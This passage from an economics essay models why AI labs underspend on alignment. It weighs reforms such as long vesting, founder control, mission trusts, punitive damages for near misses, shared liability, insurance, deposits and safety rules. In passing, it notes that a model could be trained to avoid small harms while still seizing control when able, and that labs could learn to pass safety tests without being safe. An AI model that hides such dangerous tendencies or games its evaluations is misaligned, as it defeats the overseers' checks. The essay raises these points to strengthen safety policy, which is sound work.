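The shape of the curve matters as much as these ratios. If labs ran out of useful alignment work at $6 billion, as people who think the field is short of ideas might expect, the social optimum would be $6 billion however bad the catastrophe, and the externality gap would be only $0.5 billion.

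### Why each reform needs the other

Full liability raises the pressured manager's spending only to $22 billion because she discounts future claims against the lab as she does other future costs. The remaining shortfall is $4.6 billion, the same as the original myopia gap, but it matters less now because the risk is already close to its best level.

Short-termism matters much more if claims arrive late. Suppose the manager multiplies a loss by 40% for every year of delay, so a loss five years away counts for about 1% of its value. With neither reform, she spends nothing on alignment. Full liability alone raises spending to $3.7 billion and patience alone raises it to $5.5 billion, but the two together raise it to $26.6 billion. If the loss is six years away, liability alone doesn't raise spending at all. When claims arrive this late, the reforms are complements, because each makes the other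 more effective.

Longer horizons can also do harm. Stein's manager cuts any spending that pays off later and that investors cannot see, which includes both alignment work and slow research into more capable models. A patient manager would restore funding for both. If the extra capabilities make the model harder to align, each reduction in risk costs more, so the $5 billion in the formula rises.

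Suppose the extra research triples the cost of alignment to $15 billion. The first dollar of alignment spending then saves shareholders only one dollar, so even a patient owner spends nothing. The risk is 1%, compared with 0.83% under a pressured manager whose lab has not done the extra research. The socially optimal spending rises to about $63 billion. In this example, longer horizons lower the risk only if the extra research keeps the cost of alignment below two and a half times its original level.

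How much this matters depends on whether investor pressure holds capability research back today. Investors reward a lab for releasing better models, so their pressure probably does little to slow research that will soon lead to a product, though it may do more to slow research with a distant payoff. A reform that lengthened horizons only for alignment work would avoid the problem, but barring executives from selling their shares for ten years rewards any investment that pays off within that time, not just alignment work.

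### Ways to lengthen horizons

Long vesting makes executives wait years before they can sell shares they receive as pay. In the calculation, this raises the weight they give to later payoffs. If managers in Stein's strong case sold a twentieth of their shares instead of a fifth, that weight would rise from 40% to 76%, and alignment spending from $0.9 billion to $4.1 billion.

There is good evidence that vesting affects investment. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2012), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, measured how much of a chief executive's stock and options would vest in each quarter. Boards had set the vesting dates years earlier, so the dates are unlikely to reflect the company's current investment opportunities. When the amount vesting was one standard deviation higher, annualized growth in research and capital spending fell by 0.2% of the company's assets, or 11% of the average rate of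 investment. Companies also gave more optimistic earnings guidance in those quarters. Ladika and Sautner studied options that vested ahead of schedule and also found that chief executives with shorter-term incentives spend less on long-term investment.

These results do not show that the lost investment was worth making. Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, points out that even when incentives clearly cause an action, it is hard to show that the action reduced the company's long-run value. The studies also cover research and equipment in general, not safety work. An effect of around 11% is far smaller than the 83% cut in the strong case above, but it reflects only a moderate change in incentives, not the full effect of investor pressure.

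The main objection to long vesting is that it postpones the temptation to push up the share price. An executive whose shares all vest in 2031 has a strong reason to raise the price that year. A board can address this by spreading out the vesting dates and making some shares vest only after the executive has left. The vesting rules would also have to cover more than the top executives, because the engineers who decide which tests to repeat own shares too.

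Loyalty shares reward investors, usually with extra votes, for keeping their shares. French law, for example, gives double votes by default to shares in listed companies once the same holder has had them registered for two years. Loyalty shares can make a hostile takeover harder and give patient investors more say over executives' pay, but they don't change how many shares managers plan to sell. Critics object that investors who hold for longer may know no more about a lab's hidden work than other investors. At a young company, the longest holders are mostly founders and early backers. These insiders do know more, but giving them the extra votes makes loyalty shares a weaker form of founder control.

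At its best, founder control frees managers from investor pressure, which raises the 40% to 100% and closes the whole myopia gap. Jensen's objection is that nobody can stop a founder who wastes money or misjudges the danger. A common compromise is to end the founder's special votes after a fixed period. As the end of that period approaches, however, the founder has more reason to impress the investors who will soon be able to replace her.

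A mission trust, such as Anthropic's, gives some control to people who have no shares to sell. If the trustees can appoint directors but care only about good management, they affect the calculation much as founder control does. Trustees with a duty to protect outsiders could do more, because they would have reason to spend past the $5.5 billion that suits shareholders. But trustees depend on the lab for information, and founders or shareholders may be able to overrule them. A lab could give its trustees their own evaluators and make their powers harder to remove, but its owners would have to agree to this at their own expense.

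### Can patience ever fix an externality?

A reform that only makes managers more patient cannot raise spending above the shareholder optimum of $5.5 billion, which already accounts for lawsuits, regulation and lost customers many years from now. This follows almost directly from the definitions, so the interesting question is whether real horizon reforms also change anything besides managers' patience.

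Patience would not end the race between labs either, because, as Tan notes, the incentive to deploy first holds whatever their discount rates. He adds that, according to Growiec and Prettner, a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, so they invest less in reducing that risk. A pay contract can do little about impatience caused by the risk itself.

The exception is a controller who personally cares about outsiders. Suppose a founder values a dollar of benefit to other people at one cent. She would spend about $8 billion on alignment if she owned the whole lab, but about $21 billion if she controlled the votes while owning only 2% of the shares. The larger amount would close roughly three-quarters of the externality gap. As in a shareholder vote, a little concern for outsiders raises spending a lot when others pay most of the cost. With no such concern, she would spend $5.5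 billion in both cases.

Founder control gives a founder a longer horizon, and it may also let her act on her concern about the danger. That concern, rather than her patience, closes the externality gap. Investors would probably replace a manager who spent four times what was best for them, but they can't replace a founder who controls the company. The same control protects a founder who thinks the danger is imaginary or who believes that only her own lab can be trusted to win the race. Founders also retire and sell. Controlling founders can therefore narrow the gap while they remain in charge, but the public can't make them do so.

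### Making labs pay for the harm they cause

Ordinary liability would not change the central calculation, because the owners would already lose the whole lab in the catastrophe. Liability works better for accidents that the lab could survive and pay for. Trout finds little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof in the traditional sense. His finding is plausible for many of the accidents he has in mind, since he counts any accident that does more than about $100 million of damage as catastrophic.

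Legal scholars disagree about how careful a lab must be to escape liability. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, applies to AI Shavell's point that negligence can strengthen the incentives of a company that cannot pay for the whole harm. He imagines a developer with $5 billion of assets that could cause $200 billion of damage and can choose one of three safety regimes:

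| Safety regime | Cost | Risk of the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% |

Without any of them, the risk is 2%. Under strict liability, moving from the basic to the advanced regime costs the developer $40 million and reduces its expected losses by only $25 million, although it prevents $1 billion of expected harm. Negligence changes the comparison if a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care. The advanced regime then costs the developer $50 million with no further liability, whereas the basic regime costs it $60 million, including the expected loss of its assets.

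Ramakrishnan believes the rule would also encourage the comprehensive regime, but with these numbers the incentive is too weak. A developer that took no precautions would expect to lose only $100 million, half of what the comprehensive regime costs. A negligence rule can therefore lead a company with limited assets to take more precautions, but only if they cost less than the company would expect to lose without them.

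In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes letting courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident related to a much larger danger. Labs would then pay for the larger danger before any catastrophe occurs. The aim, according to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for labs to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

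Suppose the same fault would cause a thousand near misses for every $100 trillion catastrophe. Damages of $100 billion for each near miss would then make the lab's expected payments equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe. The payments would also come sooner, so a pressured manager would take them more seriously than a claim after a disaster. But if there were only ten near misses per catastrophe, the damages for each would have to be $10 trillion, which the lab could not pay. In this example, the lab could pay the full amount only if near misses were at least 67 times as common as catastrophes.

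Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, acknowledges that the method fails for dangers that give no warning. Another objection is that labs might prevent the near misses and leave the larger danger in place, for instance by training a model not to commit small thefts without changing what it would do if it could take control. In the discussion of his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil replies that damages should depend heavily on how far the measures that prevent the small harm also reduce the large one. This is the right principle, but a court would need alignment researchers to tell it how much those measures reduce the large harm, and the researchers may not know.

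Courts would also have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that never happened. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that every policy to reduce AI risk depends, at least implicitly, on such an estimate. The calculation suggests that even a rough estimate could do a lot of good. If courts charged the lab for only $10 trillion of the $100 trillion, patient managers would spend $15.7 billion, nearly three times the amount that would be best for shareholders without liability.

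American law would have to change first. Punitive damages require malicious or reckless conduct, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that might have happened. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change, and a statute could also announce the rule before the first accident. He would combine punitive damages with strict liability. To prove negligence, a victim would have to name a reasonable precaution that the lab failed to take, and deciding not to build the model would not count. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that a court could treat releasing a model with a large remaining risk as negligent in itself.

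### How liability can backfire

A lab that expects lawsuits has less reason to look for evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying for AI because most of the expertise needed to understand the risks is inside the labs. Legislatures could impose extra damages when a lab fails to investigate or disclose a harm. They could also make directors personally liable after a catastrophe if the lab had employed no independent evaluators. Personal liability would affect managers as well as owners, though a manager near retirement might still discount it. Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would fully remove the incentive to stay ignorant.

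A large claim can also make a lab more reckless while it waits for the verdict. Suppose the imaginary lab has a 50% chance of losing a case that would bankrupt it. Its owners expect to keep $750 billion of their $1.5 trillion, so they have half as much to lose in a catastrophe, and the amount they want to spend on alignment falls from $5.5 billion to $2 billion. They may also want the lab to race faster in the hope of earning enough to survive losing the case, which economists call gambling for resurrection.

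This is a serious problem for near-miss damages, since the awards must be very large to reflect the harm from a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan suggests that a negligence rule might reduce the problem, because a jury that sees the lab behaving recklessly in the meantime is less likely to believe it was careful before. Requiring the lab to carry insurance would also help, because an insurer could pay the claim and then insist on more care.

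### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a lab cannot pay all the damages from a catastrophe, the other frontier labs should cover the rest. The idea comes from the state associations that pay policyholders when an American insurer fails. Each lab's share would depend on how risky it was. Labs would have a financial reason to monitor each other and to share alignment tools that now earn them little.

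Suppose, in the calculation, that the rivals are together worth another $4.5 trillion and would survive the catastrophe. The lab that caused it would still lose only $1.5 trillion, so the spending that is best for its shareholders would stay at $5.5 billion. It would spend more only if the rivals pressed it to take more care. If they could make it count their losses as its own, it would spend $12.4 billion, which would close about a third of the externality gap.

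The usual objection is moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when somebody else pays. Friedman replies that rivals would have to pay only after the responsible lab had used up its own money, so the lab would be no less careful than it is today. He also notes that victims already bear the losses from a lab's recklessness, and rivals are in a better position to object.

His suggested measures of riskiness are a bigger problem. They include computing power, the number of parameters in a lab's models and revenue from AI, all of which are easier to observe than how careful a lab is. Under these measures, a lab that doubled its alignment spending would owe the same share as before. The scheme would work better if the shares depended on the findings of outside evaluators, but rivals would then argue over those findings. The scheme also needs courts that hold the first lab liable and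 antitrust law that lets competitors agree on safety standards.

### Charging before anything goes wrong

Mandatory insurance can affect both gaps because a lab pays its premium now. Trout notes that managers often stay in their jobs for only a few years, so they are hard to hold accountable for very rare accidents. A premium that falls when the lab takes more care gives them an immediate reason to act. He also reports that studies of environmental damage find that requiring insurance can improve outcomes.

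Suppose the lab must insure $100 billion of the possible harm, and the insurer can see its alignment work and adjust the premium immediately. The pressured manager counts the premium in full and the lab's own later losses at 40% of their value, so she spends $1.7 billion on alignment instead of $0.9 billion. If the insurance covered all $100 trillion of the harm, she would spend $26.5 billion, almost exactly the social optimum, with the same horizon. If the insurer could not see the work, the premium would be a fixed cost and would not affect her spending.

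No insurer could cover $100 trillion, and many are reluctant to cover even AI losses of ordinary size, as CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes. Insurance also creates moral hazard, and insurers may underprice risks to win business. Trout therefore prefers an insurance requirement limited to catastrophic risks. He wants it to encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the labs, and to forbid a lab from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising more money through catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their capital if a defined disaster occurs. These bonds could raise the amount covered, but not to anything near $100 trillion.

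*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme for risks that nobody can insure. The state would promise to cover the harm and charge each developer a fee for its share of the risk. The fee could improve the lab's incentives even if the state could never pay the claim in full, so the scheme would work much like a tax on expected harm. The imaginary lab would owe a fee of about $5 billion if it spent the socially optimal amount on alignment, and $833 billion if it went on spending only $0.9 billion.

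Setting the fee would require estimating a tiny probability. Trout would survey experts, including people at the labs, and pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. This is meant to encourage honesty, but it cannot supply knowledge that none of the experts has. People at the labs would also have a strong interest in a low estimate, which could easily outweigh the reward for honesty.

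A simpler tax on computing power would not require the estimate. But if careful and careless labs pay the same tax, the level of alignment spending that is best for shareholders stays at $5.5 billion. The tax might slow development, which could be valuable for other reasons, but it would not make alignment work more profitable.

A subsidy would make that work cheaper, but the government would have to pay about 98.5% of the cost to reach the social optimum through subsidies alone. The lab would then have an even stronger reason to relabel its ordinary engineering. Subsidies make more sense for research that every lab can use, which Weil treats as a separate problem that liability cannot solve.

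*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes using the fees to pay for such research through quadratic financing, a matching system that favours projects with many contributors. If five labs each gave $4 million to a project, the formula would add $80 million of public money, for a total of $100 million. A single lab giving $20 million would get no match. This rewards research that several labs want, though labs could cheat by agreeing to support each other's favourite projects.

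Tan suggests that a lab should hand over a large deposit before it deploys AGI, and lose it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. In the earlier example of two firms racing, a firm deploys first for any prize above $62.5 billion. By Tan's formula, a $500 billion deposit raises that threshold to $187.5 billion. The formula assumes the firm loses the deposit only if the system fails. If the firm lost it for any uncertified launch, as Tan's description of the rule implies, the threshold would be $687.5 billion.

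A deposit solves the problem of collecting money after a disaster, but a firm might still forfeit it for a large enough prize. Tan would therefore combine it with a windfall clause, an agreement to share the profits from AGI, so that losing the race costs less. The certificate would also have to be reliable. If evaluators could not detect a dangerous model, the deposit would only encourage labs to pass their tests.

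### Common safety rules

A law can also require safety work directly. If it required the imaginary lab to do $15 billion of specified alignment work, the risk would fall to 0.05% whether its managers were patient or pressured. Neither kind of manager would voluntarily do more, because another dollar spent would save shareholders only 15 cents. Both would also have reason to do the required work as cheaply as possible, so inspectors would be necessary even at a lab with very patient owners.

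Rules that apply to every lab have an advantage over charges on a single lab because no lab loses customers by complying. They can also cover delay, which a spending requirement would not. Labs could still move to a country with weaker rules, a problem Weil also raises for liability. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, and common safety rules would need a similar agreement.

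The main objection is that regulators know less than the labs and move more slowly. Friedman's example is a rule that requires audits only above a certain model size, which would fail if smaller models became dangerous. A rule could instead require labs to investigate their own risks and give independent evaluators enough access to check the results. Such a rule would require less technical foresight from legislators and would directly address the incentive that liability gives labs to stay ignorant of their risks.

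Ramakrishnan has moved in this direction. In 2024 he wrote that detailed regulation might be premature and that governments should build on liability law. He now thinks dangerous capabilities are emerging and that independent parties need legal power to check labs before harm occurs. Recent American laws already require frontier developers to adopt safety protocols against some catastrophic behaviour. How much these protocols close the externality gap depends on what inspectors can verify, since a lab can write a thorough protocol and still assign too few people to carry it out.
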